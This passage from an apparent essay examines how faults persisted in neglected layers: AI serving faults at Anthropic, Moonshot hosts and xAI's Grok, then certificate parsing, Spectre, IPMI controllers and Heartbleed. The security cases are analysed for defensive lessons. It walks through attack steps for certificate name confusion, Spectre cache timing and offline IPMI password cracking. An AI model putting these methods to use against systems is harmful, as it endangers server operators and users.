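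One could try to verify the code itself instead of a description of the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verification tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools were correct on about 11 per cent of the examples, wrong on about 3 per cent, and reached no verdict on the rest. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters. The tools had improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the test set, so some of the weakness seems to have come from nobody having tried them on such code.

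None of these methods comes close to verifying a commercial chatbot, so the evidence for large language models comes from failures in deployed systems.

### Claude in the summer of 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, confirmed this. One bug affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

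Anthropic then published a technical report on three separate infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. An evaluation of the models before release could have been perfectly accurate without revealing these faults to users.

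Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) mentions that people have discussed how difficult this is. Different kinds of chip need different kernels and compilers, so a good result on one platform is weak evidence about the other two.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Average test scores may miss such faults partly because the drop they cause can be smaller than random variation. If a fault completely ruins one reply in a hundred, the average falls by at most one percentage point. On a test of 500 questions, each with an even chance of a correct answer, luck alone typically moves the score by about 2.2 points. To detect the fault, the engineers would need many more questions or a way to separate the affected requests from the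 rest.

Operations engineers could have caught faults like these by sending identical prompts to every type of server and comparing the replies. Red-teamers look for harmful replies, not slightly worse ones, and a proof about the model would not cover how requests are routed. In the end, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had already reported another fault, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Users can't tell from the outside whether a drop in quality is a bug or a deliberate way to save resources, and Anthropic also felt it necessary to deny that it ever lowers quality on purpose, for instance when demand is high.

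### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The next series of complaints concerned the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product and says that the API, through which other programs use the models, was unaffected.

| Change | In force in 2026 | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
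| Delete old reasoning when a user returns after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| Tell the model to keep its text short | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy replies | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic changed the default effort setting deliberately and later regretted it. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the change. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

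A coding agent's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. A bug made Claude's harness instruct the service, on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, to keep only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made some customers reach their usage limits sooner, because the changing history prevented the service from reusing earlier computation.

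The bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They describe the bug as lying at the intersection of the harness, the interface to the model and the model's extended reasoning.

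If modular design causes gaps, one would expect to find them here. But all three parts belonged to the same company, so such gaps evidently don't require a supply chain of separate firms. One case can't show whether integrated companies have fewer of them than others.

The instruction about length was two short sentences of ordinary English, which no software test would treat as code. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no problem. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions) one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed that the instruction had caused the 3 per cent drop in how well the product wrote programs, and Anthropic withdrew it at once.

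Anthropic's own evaluators could have caught the problem with the length instruction by running the wider tests before release, and a reviewer who could see all the relevant code could have caught the deletion bug. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change and the surrounding code to its models, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than routine review because Anthropic already knew the change contained a serious mistake.

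Users again noticed the problems first. Stella Laurenzo, who is not one of Anthropic's investigators, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had stopped researching problems before editing and had begun editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit. In that account, Anthropic thanks the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, and says that they ultimately made it possible to identify and fix the problems.

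According to InfoQ, Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of Claude Code from the public. Anthropic has promised to have more staff use the public version, test every system prompt change on each model separately, and gradually release changes that might lower the model's intelligence.

### The same model on different hosts

When a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and it created a test called K2 Vendor Verifier to compare how other hosts handle tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether each reply ends in a tool call and what the call contains.

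Agreement on when to call a tool has a standard measure, the F1 score. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool for 100 prompts and a host does so for 90, of which 80 are the same. The host's precision P is 80/90, the share of its calls that Moonshot's service also made. Its recall R is 80/100, the share of Moonshot's calls that it matched. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) ≈ 0.84

A second measure is the share of calls whose details fit the format that the tool requires.

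A test that checks only the format of tool calls can miss a large difference in how often the model makes them. In results from 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* records 1,958 tool calls from the company's standard service for Kimi K2 Thinking, 1,984 from its faster service and 1,703 from the hosting company Fireworks. Every call had the right format, so Fireworks would have got full marks on such a test, although it made 13 per cent fewer calls than the standard service. Some difference is normal because the model picks words partly at random, but Moonshot's own two services differed by only about 1 per cent. In the shop, each missing call could mean that a customer doesn't get a refund.

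Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later model Kimi K2.6, describes how the company came to see this as a general problem. Users had reported odd benchmark scores, many of which came from wrong sampler settings, so Moonshot enforced the right settings in its own interface. It then noticed that its own service and another company's performed very differently on one benchmark. It tested various hosts and found that such differences were "widespread".

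The company now publishes a wider set of checks. One confirms that the host enforces the sampler settings, and others cover images, tool calls and programming. Another uses difficult mathematics problems to make the model write long answers, because cache faults and damage from quantisation (storing weights less precisely to save memory) may not show up in short ones. Running all the checks took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. A hosting company can run them for each new model, but a small business choosing between hosts probably can't.

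When a developer tried to reproduce Moonshot's near-perfect tool calling on the vLLM serving engine, part of the trouble came from the chat template, a component that few people test. The resulting guide, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, advises people to use copies of the model with chat templates from after particular updates. Older copies had the right weights, but their templates worked less well with the engine.

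Responsibility was divided in this case because Moonshot supplied the weights and the template, volunteers and companies developed the engine, and each host chose its own settings. Any host's operations engineers could have compared their service with Moonshot's. In practice, users complained and Moonshot investigated, because its reputation suffered when others ran its model badly. Moonshot now works with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and another engine to fix the causes, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can test them before release.

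Moonshot's comparison has a built-in bias because it treats the company's own service as correct, so a fault in that service would count against every host that did not share it. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades by selling access to Kimi. These are reasons to want an independent comparison, but they don't explain the repairs to settings and templates.

A different approach is to check the computation itself. *TAO* (2025) proposes a protocol for disputes over whether someone ran a network as agreed. The protocol allows for each operation's normal rounding differences and narrows a dispute to a single operation that takes little compute to recheck. This could expose a host that secretly ran a different computation, but it would not help if the host ran the right weights on an input built with the wrong template.

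### Changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it went on to discuss "white genocide" at length. Grok stopped within a few hours, but xAI gave no explanation for more than a day.

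xAI then said, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised further checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

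This had little to do with how carefully anyone had tested the model. Application security specialists know how to prevent one employee from changing a live system alone, and xAI could have treated the prompt like any other sensitive code, as its review process already did in principle. The public spotted the change immediately because the replies were strange. A subtler instruction, such as one to favour a particular supplier, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

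In July 2025 xAI itself changed Grok's instructions to make it assume that media viewpoints are biased. Users accused the bot of tilting to the political right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Stricter access control would not have prevented the change, because the system's owner chose it. Published prompts let outsiders see that the wording has changed, provided the published text is the one in use, but outsiders cannot tell from the text alone how much the replies will change.

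### Whether these were ordinary engineering faults

One could reply that all this is a normal part of running software, and that AI companies find and fix bugs as other software companies do. Much of the evidence supports this view. Anthropic had engineers who could trace a fault through several systems, and xAI had a review process. The remedies were gradual releases, wider tests, tighter control over who may change what, and comparisons between servers, none of which required a new branch of research.

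The reply is less convincing about who finds the faults. Users found, or helped find, the problems with Claude, Claude Code, Kimi and Grok, but they have no access to the servers and often cannot tell whether a bad answer is due to a fault or to chance. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The company had people responsible for repairing the product but no reliable way to notice that it had become slightly worse.

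Crashes are much easier to notice and investigate. In 2026 OpenAI engineers spent weeks on mysterious crashes in Rockset, a data service that ChatGPT uses for search. Each crash leaves a core dump, a copy of the program's memory, and the engineers looked for patterns across many of these. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) calls this method population-level analysis. The crashes came from two unrelated bugs that had looked like one impossible bug, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Fixes 18-Year-Old GNU libunwind Bug by Treating Crash Debugging Like Epidemiology* (2026). One of the two had been in libunwind, a widely used software library, for 18 years.

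The case suggests that AI companies can deal with very obscure faults, even in code that nobody in the AI industry owns. But the engineers had crashes to count, and a reply with a subtle mistake leaves no core dump. Obviously malformed replies are harder to detect than crashes but easier to detect than subtle mistakes. On 14 August 2026, some customers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra received incomplete or garbled output for about 11 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of a status notice. By comparison, the first of Claude's faults in 2025 lasted a month.

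Anderson's economic argument predicts this difference, since crashes cost the operator money and slightly worse answers mostly hurt the customer. A simpler explanation is that crashes are easier to detect, and these cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic did have something to lose from the complaints about Claude Code, and it reset all subscribers' usage limits as an apology.

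Relying on owners to fix their own faults works less well for openly published models, because no single owner controls the whole program. Moonshot can correct its template and help to repair an engine, but it can't make a host install the new version. Instead, it publishes a table of results and hopes that hosts will want to look good in it.

The public reports are also a biased sample of faults. A company has no reason to explain at length a fault that its own tests caught before release, so published cases will tend to be ones that users found. Faults that nobody has noticed are missing altogether. Judging how well the companies' own checks work would require their internal records of how many faults they caught before release, and none of these reports includes that number.

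## Earlier computing layers that no field looked after

AI products are too new to show the effects of decades of neglect, but other parts of computing have longer records. Serious flaws lasted for years in the programs that read web certificates, in processors, in the small computers that manage servers, and in the encryption library OpenSSL. These cases lacked different things, although people often describe them all as neglect. One Linux kernel flaw that researchers often cite was harmless.

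### Two readings of one certificate

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a file that links the bank's web address to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. The authority and the browser both have to read the address, usually with different software.

*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed that different programs could read different addresses in the same certificate, because the common name, the field that holds the address, can occur several times. For example, an attacker could apply for a certificate with four common names: her own site, two banks and an asterisk, which stands for any site.

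| Software | Common names it uses | Sites the certificate is good for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, as commonly used | The first | The attacker's own |
| Internet Explorer | All of them, but not a bare asterisk | The attacker's and both banks |
| Firefox | The last | Every site |

A certificate authority that uses OpenSSL checks only that the applicant controls her own site, then signs her certificate. She can then impersonate either bank to Internet Explorer users, and any site to Firefox users. The attack doesn't break any encryption or crash any of the programs. It works because the programs follow different rules, each of which would be harmless if they all followed it.

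Kaminsky and colleagues found more mismatches of this kind, including one in how programs find the end of a piece of text. Some store the text's length and read that many characters, while others read until they reach a zero byte. An attacker could therefore request a certificate for a name made up of the bank's address, a zero byte and her own domain. The authority would look up who owned the domain at the end, but the browser would stop at the zero byte and read only the bank's address.

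Another disagreement came from arithmetic. Each type of field has a number, and the number for a common name ends in 3. If the attacker used 2⁶⁴ + 3 instead, the authority's software would not recognise the field and would ignore it, as authorities have to do with the many fields they cannot check. Internet Explorer's number wrapped around on reaching 2⁶⁴:

(2⁶⁴ + 3) mod 2⁶⁴ = 3

It therefore treated the field as a common name.

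Cryptographers had studied the signatures closely, but a signature proves only that the bytes have not changed, not what they mean. Browser developers relied on the authority to have checked the name, and the authority had checked a name, but not necessarily the same one. One of the main certificates that browsers used in 2009 dates from January 1996, so this arrangement was about 13 years old. Repairing it was awkward because, as Kaminsky and colleagues put it, the problem was "smeared across" browser makers, the makers of cryptographic libraries, and certificate authorities. For the certificate with several names, they thought the library makers had to change their code, while browser makers and certificate authorities might have to agree on a policy and find out how exposed they were.

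### How LangSec began

Meredith Patterson came to security from the study of formal languages. In the O'Reilly interview *Meredith Patterson on using language to build trustworthy systems*, she recalls a dinner where another graduate student, who worked on security, described how attackers slip extra commands into database queries through web forms. Defenders, he said, try to block them with lists of forbidden patterns. She thought this defense was silly, because the query language SQL has a grammar of a well-understood type and a program can check a query against it.

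Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, turned this idea into a general argument and gave the certificate flaw a simple definition. A sender with a message M encodes it with a function E, and the receiver decodes the result with a function D. An attacker has something to work with wherever

D(E(M)) ≠ M

To find inputs that two programs interpret differently, an auditor gives both programs the same input, writes out the structure each one finds, and lists the differences. Testing can't rule out differences entirely. A procedure can decide whether two grammars for simple formats accept exactly the same inputs, but mathematicians have proved that no such procedure can exist for sufficiently complex formats. Sassaman and colleagues concluded that designers should keep formats simple and that programmers should generate parsers from a grammar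 instead of writing them by hand.

Most of the theory that security specialists needed was decades old, familiar to language theorists and used every day by designers of programming languages. This is good evidence of a gap between disciplines, although it comes from the people who filled the gap. According to LangSec's website, the field held its first workshop in May 2014, alongside a leading security conference in San Jose.

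In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), one of the workshop's founders says that it took almost a decade to understand how much disagreements between parsers mattered. By then, these disagreements had caused a series of well-known flaws, including some in web servers, macOS and GitLab.

### The Linux flaw that did no harm

*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) opens with a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for reading the headers of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Programmers fixed the code in 2019, when it was about 20 years old. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example. This seems like extreme neglect, since almost every Linux machine runs this code on data from strangers.

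The flaw concerned TCP options, short optional entries at the end of a header. Most start with a byte for the kind of option, followed by a byte for its length. If only one byte of the header was left and it announced such an option, the code looked for the length one byte beyond the end. In Xiao (2019), in *ipv4*, the email thread in which a programmer reported this and proposed a two-line fix, the kernel developer Eric Dumazet replied about six hours later that reading the byte was harmless. At least 320 bytes of the kernel's own data follow the header, so the read could not go astray. The code then made two checks:

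1. If the option's length is less than 2, stop.
2. If the length is greater than the number of bytes left, stop.

With one byte left, every possible length is either less than 2 or greater than 1, so the code always stopped. Dumazet approved the fix anyway because it would make the code "obviously correct for all eyes and various tools". Another maintainer applied it the next day.

The people responsible for this parser clearly knew it well and answered quickly. The flaw didn't cause a crash, so fuzzers that only look for crashes would probably have missed it. The fact that the flaw lasted so long is therefore weak evidence of neglect.

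Other parts of the kernel read TCP options with their own code, and some had the same fault. NVD's *CVE-2021-47244* describes it in the code for multipath TCP, which sends one connection over several routes, and lists the 2019 fix as the inspiration for the repair. Miller's *Merge branch 'tcp-options-oob-fixes'* records a set of changes that corrected several places at once, though it notes that many more didn't have the bug. As with the copied code in AI serving engines, fixing the original did not fix the other copies.

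### Spectre and the work a processor throws away

Modern processors use speculative execution to avoid waiting for slow steps to finish. If a program should continue only when a number is below a limit, and the limit has yet to arrive from memory, the processor predicts the outcome based on past outcomes and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and goes back. This technique has been common in desktop processors since the mid-1990s.

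Spectre, which became public in January 2018, uses the discarded work to steal data. In its simplest form, a program holds a list of 16 items and a secret stored elsewhere in memory:

1. The attacker asks for items 1 to 16 many times, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. She asks for an item far beyond the end of the list, at the position where the secret is stored.
3. While waiting for the limit, the processor guesses that the request is valid and reads one byte of the secret.
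4. The program's next instruction uses that byte to choose which of 256 places in memory to read. The processor carries this out too, and copies that place into its cache, a small and fast memory.
5. The limit arrives, and the processor discards the byte. The copy stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the byte.

The program contains the correct check, and by the processor's official description it never reads the secret.

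Chip designers considered a processor correct if it left the same values in its registers and memory as it would have by carrying out the instructions one by one. A processor could try instructions and discard the results without violating this standard, which did not cover timing. Security researchers knew that timing could reveal secrets, but they mostly treated this as a problem for people writing encryption software, and reasoned about the instructions that a program carries out, not the ones that a processor tries and abandons. Formal verification researchers started from the processor's official description, so their proofs about programs also left out timing and abandoned instructions.

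Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero and a group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher independently found Spectre, a flaw in speculative execution, the technique by which processors guess which instructions they will need and run them early. The technique had been common for more than 20 years. Google told the chip makers in June 2017. Browser makers then made their clocks less precise and separated websites from one another, and compiler developers found ways to block some of the dangerous guesses. In February 2018 Intel began offering up to $250,000 for reports of similar leaks. Researchers have kept finding new variants since, which suggests that the original discovery exposed a large unexamined area rather than a single mistake.

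Chip makers had plenty of money, large testing departments and undisputed responsibility for their processors, but it had not occurred to them that work a processor started and then discarded could be useful to an attacker.

### The computer inside the server

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, memory and network connection, and lets an administrator restart or reinstall the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. Controllers from different makers support a common protocol, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI).

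The security researcher Dan Farmer examined the IPMI controller in servers with a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *IPMI*, Farmer (2013) describes the controller as a "parasitic server" that had a secret design and had been on most server motherboards for 10 or 15 years. It could control the whole machine, but the machine's owner couldn't log in to the controller, repair it or check it with ordinary security software.

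One of the worst flaws is part of the protocol. When somebody asks to log in, the controller replies with a code that it calculates from the account's password and several values that it sends openly:

code = HMAC(password, open values)

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. However, the controller sends the HMAC code before the visitor has proved their identity. An attacker can copy the code and run the same calculation on one password guess after another until the result matches. This causes no failed logins on the controller, and it can be fast. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives the example of some HPE controllers that shipped with an eight-digit password, which allows only 100 million possibilities, and one graphics chip can try them all in seconds.

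Several groups had reason to think that the controller was safe or was somebody else's concern. Administrators treated it as hardware. Security staff inspected the operating system, which has no access to the controller's internals. Network engineers often assumed that the controller had its own cable to a separate, private network, but Moore explains that on many boards it shares the server's ordinary connection, so it appears on the same network as the server. Responsibility for the software was also divided. Farmer's page *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* says that a controller is often the work of three or more companies: a chip maker, a firmware supplier and the company whose name is on the server.

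According to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2014 Pwnie Nominee For Best Server-Side Bug* (2014), the security world generally overlooked Farmer's paper until internet scans showed how many controllers strangers could reach. Threatpost's *IPMI protocol BMC vulnerabilities expose thousands of servers to attack* reported that HD Moore, then working with Farmer, had found 308,000 exposed controllers. CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, a US government alert, warned that attackers could gain nearly the same control over a server as someone with physical access to it. The Register (2014) reported that, a year later, Farmer found more than 230,000 exposed controllers and calculated that a handful of basic weaknesses would let an attacker into over 90 per cent of them.

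A year after the flaws became public, most exposed controllers were still open to attack, despite a government warning and free testing tools. Researchers went on publishing new flaws almost every year. In 2021 Farmer wrote that not much had changed. Manufacturers had added a newer protocol but kept the old one running beside it, and the IPMI specification had last changed in 2015. According to Moore's talk, attackers used a flaw in HPE's controllers to break in and spread ransomware in 2017 and 2018, and in 2021 researchers described malware that ran on the controller and could erase the server's disks. In June 2025 CISA added a controller flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities for the first time.

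Moore scanned the internet again in 2026. Of 40,634 public addresses that responded to IPMI, this is how many still had the main flaws from 2013:

| Flaw | Can the owner switch it off? | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives strangers a code for guessing the password | No, the protocol requires it | 59.4% |
| Accepts a login with no user name | Yes | 18.7% |
| Lets anyone with a valid user name skip the password | Yes | 1.7% |

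The most common flaw by far is the one that no single company could remove without departing from the standard. The exact figures are uncertain, since another part of the talk gives 50,945 responding addresses. The apparent drop from 308,000 is also hard to interpret, because Moore started from a list of likely addresses this time and more than a fifth of the machines that answered were decoys set up to attract attackers. Controllers on company networks gave out the code more often than public ones. In a sample from corporate inventories, about 85 per cent of those that responded did so.

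### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections, and by 2014 a large share of websites depended on it. In March 2012 the project released a version with a small new feature called the heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message to check that the connection is still open and the other sends the same text back.

A heartbeat message includes the length of its text, and the record that carries the message has its own length. According to Farrow, the software checked one length and used the other. An attacker could send one character and claim to have sent 65,535, and the server would reply with that character and about 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in its memory. That could include other people's passwords or the server's private key, and the server kept no record of the attack.

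The Heartbleed flaw stayed in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. An engineer at Google and a team at Codenomicon, a Finnish company that made testing software, found it independently, and it became public in April 2014. A doctoral student had written the feature that contained the flaw, and one of the project's developers had reviewed it. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations.

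Heartbleed, a memory error in OpenSSL, fell within established fields. Cryptographers and application security specialists all knew the library, and this kind of error was already a textbook example. Standard tools could also find it. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck ran a free fuzzer on the vulnerable version, along with a tool that reports improper memory use, and found Heartbleed in about six hours. Companies that used the library seem to have assumed that somebody must have carefully checked something so important.

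Within weeks, 13 technology companies had each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for neglected open-source projects, and OpenSSL was one of the first to benefit. Developers at Google and developers of the OpenBSD operating system each started their own version of the library.

### Missing research, missing owners and missing money

These cases look alike in hindsight, because a flaw sat for years in something that everybody used. But they need different explanations:

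| Case | Did a suitable method exist? | Was someone responsible? | Was there enough money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate names | Only in another field | For each program, but not for their agreement | Yes |
| Linux TCP options | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spectre | No | Yes | Yes |
| Server controllers | Yes | Divided among several companies | Yes |
| Heartbleed | Yes | Yes, but far too few people | No |

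We can check what each layer lacked by imagining one addition at a time. Giving Intel's testers twice the budget in 2005 would probably not have revealed Spectre, because they would have spent it looking for wrong results. Giving OpenSSL three more programmers might well have prevented Heartbleed. A new research field for server controllers would have achieved little. According to TechCentral.ie's *Many servers expose insecure out-of-band management interfaces to the Internet*, Farmer thought many of the problems would have been easy to fix if the protocol had had a serious security review. Manufacturers could have paid for one but, as one would expect from Anderson's economic argument, they had little reason to, since their customers bore the losses from an attack.

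Only Spectre and the certificate flaws therefore show a real gap between disciplines. For certificates, the missing knowledge already existed in another department, whereas for Spectre somebody had to combine what two groups knew. More than ten years earlier, researchers had published attacks that used the cache to steal encryption keys, and chip designers had always known that discarded work left traces in the cache.

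This classification depends partly on hindsight, because any flaw looks like a matter of research until a method for finding it exists, and like a matter of ownership or money afterward. Heartbleed, for example, would have been much harder to find automatically in the 1990s. The relevant time, however, is when the flaw was in use. By 2012, programmers had tools to catch errors like Heartbleed, but nobody had a tool for Spectre.

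### Layers that did not end badly

All these cases are famous because something went wrong, or seemed to. They can show that harmful flaws often come from neglected layers, but not that neglected layers usually cause harm. Suppose computing has 200 neglected layers and four of them cause disasters. Someone who studies only the disasters will find neglect every time, although the risk for each neglected layer is 2 per cent. Nobody knows how many neglected layers there really are, so nobody can calculate the real risk from these cases.

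Neglected layers that haven't caused disasters are harder to find because few people write about them. One example is the short code programmers write to split up a line of text or read a setting from a file. In *An Exploratory Study of Ad Hoc Parsers in Python*, Schröder, Goritschnig and Cito (2023) describe such parsers as everywhere but poorly understood. In a preliminary study of 12,632 functions that turn text into data, they found that more than half were shorter than 11 lines. About 57 per cent could fail with an error on unexpected input, and only 11 per cent of all the functions caught such errors.

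This is alarming by LangSec's standards, but the text these functions read usually comes from a file, often one the program's own user supplied. If the file has a mistake, the program stops with an error message and the user corrects the file. No one has measured how much trouble such parsers cause, so "little harm" here means only that no known disaster has come from them as a group. The old libunwind bug that OpenAI's engineers tracked down is a stronger example, because crashes are the worst harm it is known to have done.

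The harmful cases shared three features besides neglect. Attackers could reach the flaw, exploiting it gave them something valuable, and millions of machines had it. Strangers could reach the Heartbleed code, the certificate parsers and the server controllers over a network, and Spectre worked wherever an attacker could run a program, even a script on a web page. The TCP code was also within reach of strangers and ran everywhere, but its flaw gave them nothing. For a newly neglected layer, these features are probably a better guide to danger than neglect alone, though a handful of cases can't prove it.

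Cryptographers took charge of encryption early. In 1997 the US standards agency NIST asked for designs for a new standard cipher. It received 15 that met its conditions, and cryptographers around the world spent about two years attacking them in public before NIST chose one in 2000. That design became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which OpenSSL and most other encryption software use. Swamy and colleagues, drawing on an article by Bratus and others, point out that programmers widely accept that they should not invent their own encryption, but still write their own parsers, which can be just as dangerous.

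The public review that selected the AES cipher was one of the most thorough in computing, but the cryptographers missed a flaw that lay outside their subject, in the processor hardware. Fast versions of AES look up values in tables, and NIST's report on the competition stated that table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recovered a key from a server by measuring how long those lookups took, which depended on the processor's cache. The Spectre vulnerability later arose in the same hardware layer.

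### Which remedies worked

Verified parsers have some of the best evidence. Microsoft used them in the part of Windows that passes network messages between a server and its virtual machines. A hostile customer could control one of these machines and send malformed messages, so Swamy and colleagues replaced the handwritten parsers. Programmers describe each message format in a small language called 3D, and a tool called EverParse3D generates C code with a proof that the code stays within its memory and accepts exactly the described format. The proof also rules out one kind of "time of check to time of use" attack, in which the sender changes a byte after the code has checked it, because the generated code reads each byte only once.

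About 5,000 lines of description produced more than 23,000 lines of C in 82 seconds. Microsoft would accept the new code only if it slowed processing by no more than 2 per cent, and it met that limit. A separate security team tested it with fuzzers and found no bugs in the parsers. Some fuzzers stopped being useful because the parsers rejected all their malformed messages before they reached the code behind the parsers. Microsoft's own researchers report these results and keep the details of the security tests private. They also say that verified parsing doesn't prove the rest of the component safe.

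A proof is only as reliable as the description it is based on. Writing the descriptions for Windows took 18 months, partly because some of the formats were old and poorly documented. Fakhoury and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, draft descriptions of 20 internet formats from the official documents, and tested them against Wireshark, a popular program for inspecting network traffic. In 11 cases, the official document contained a rule that Wireshark did not enforce. For seven formats, they also compared the drafts with descriptions written by experts, and found errors in three of the experts' versions. The model also made mistakes, and two of its drafts agreed with Wireshark but left out a required rule.

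Their method also helps with disagreements like those over certificates. Given two descriptions, a solver can search for a message that one accepts and the other rejects, or prove that none exists. Ordinary programs have no such descriptions, and Bratus said in 2020 that there was still no effective way to fuzz for disagreements between them. According to EverParse's list of publications, a verified parser for the encoding certificates use came in 2023, 14 years after *PKI Layer Cake*. Commercial use has so far concentrated on flat formats such as network packets, according to *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025), so the success in Windows is weaker evidence about formats with many nested levels.

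Continuous fuzzing has the largest reported results. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz has tested open-source projects this way since 2016, and Google said in 2025 that it had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. These figures don't measure how many attacks the service prevents, and there is no comparison with similar projects that didn't use it. The service would be well suited to finding another bug like Heartbleed, but it would not have found Spectre, and it would find a disagreement about certificate names only if someone had specified the right answer.

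The effect of funded maintenance is harder to measure. After OpenSSL hired more staff, the number of published flaws in it rose, as one would expect with more people looking. The money clearly paid for people with time to review code and answer reports, which the project had lacked, but no one can observe how OpenSSL would have fared after 2014 without it.

Workshops cost little to run, but their effects are the hardest to trace. The LangSec workshop was still meeting in 2026, when *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presented a deliberately simple language for messages between AI agents. Swamy and colleagues open their paper with LangSec's argument against handwritten parsers, so the idea reached people who could change Windows. But their tool grew out of an earlier project on encrypted connections, and they might have built it without LangSec.

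Server controllers had research, publicity and government warnings, yet these changed little on their own. In 2026 Moore and his collaborators examined 282 versions of controller firmware from 40 manufacturers, using language models to do much of the reading, and confirmed 123 flaws. Flaws already known would have let an attacker without a password into 2 per cent of the exposed devices they found, and the new flaws raised that share to 23 per cent. Researchers had been publishing on these controllers since 2013, but Moore counts only one earlier discovery in that time in the part of the protocol that handles logins.
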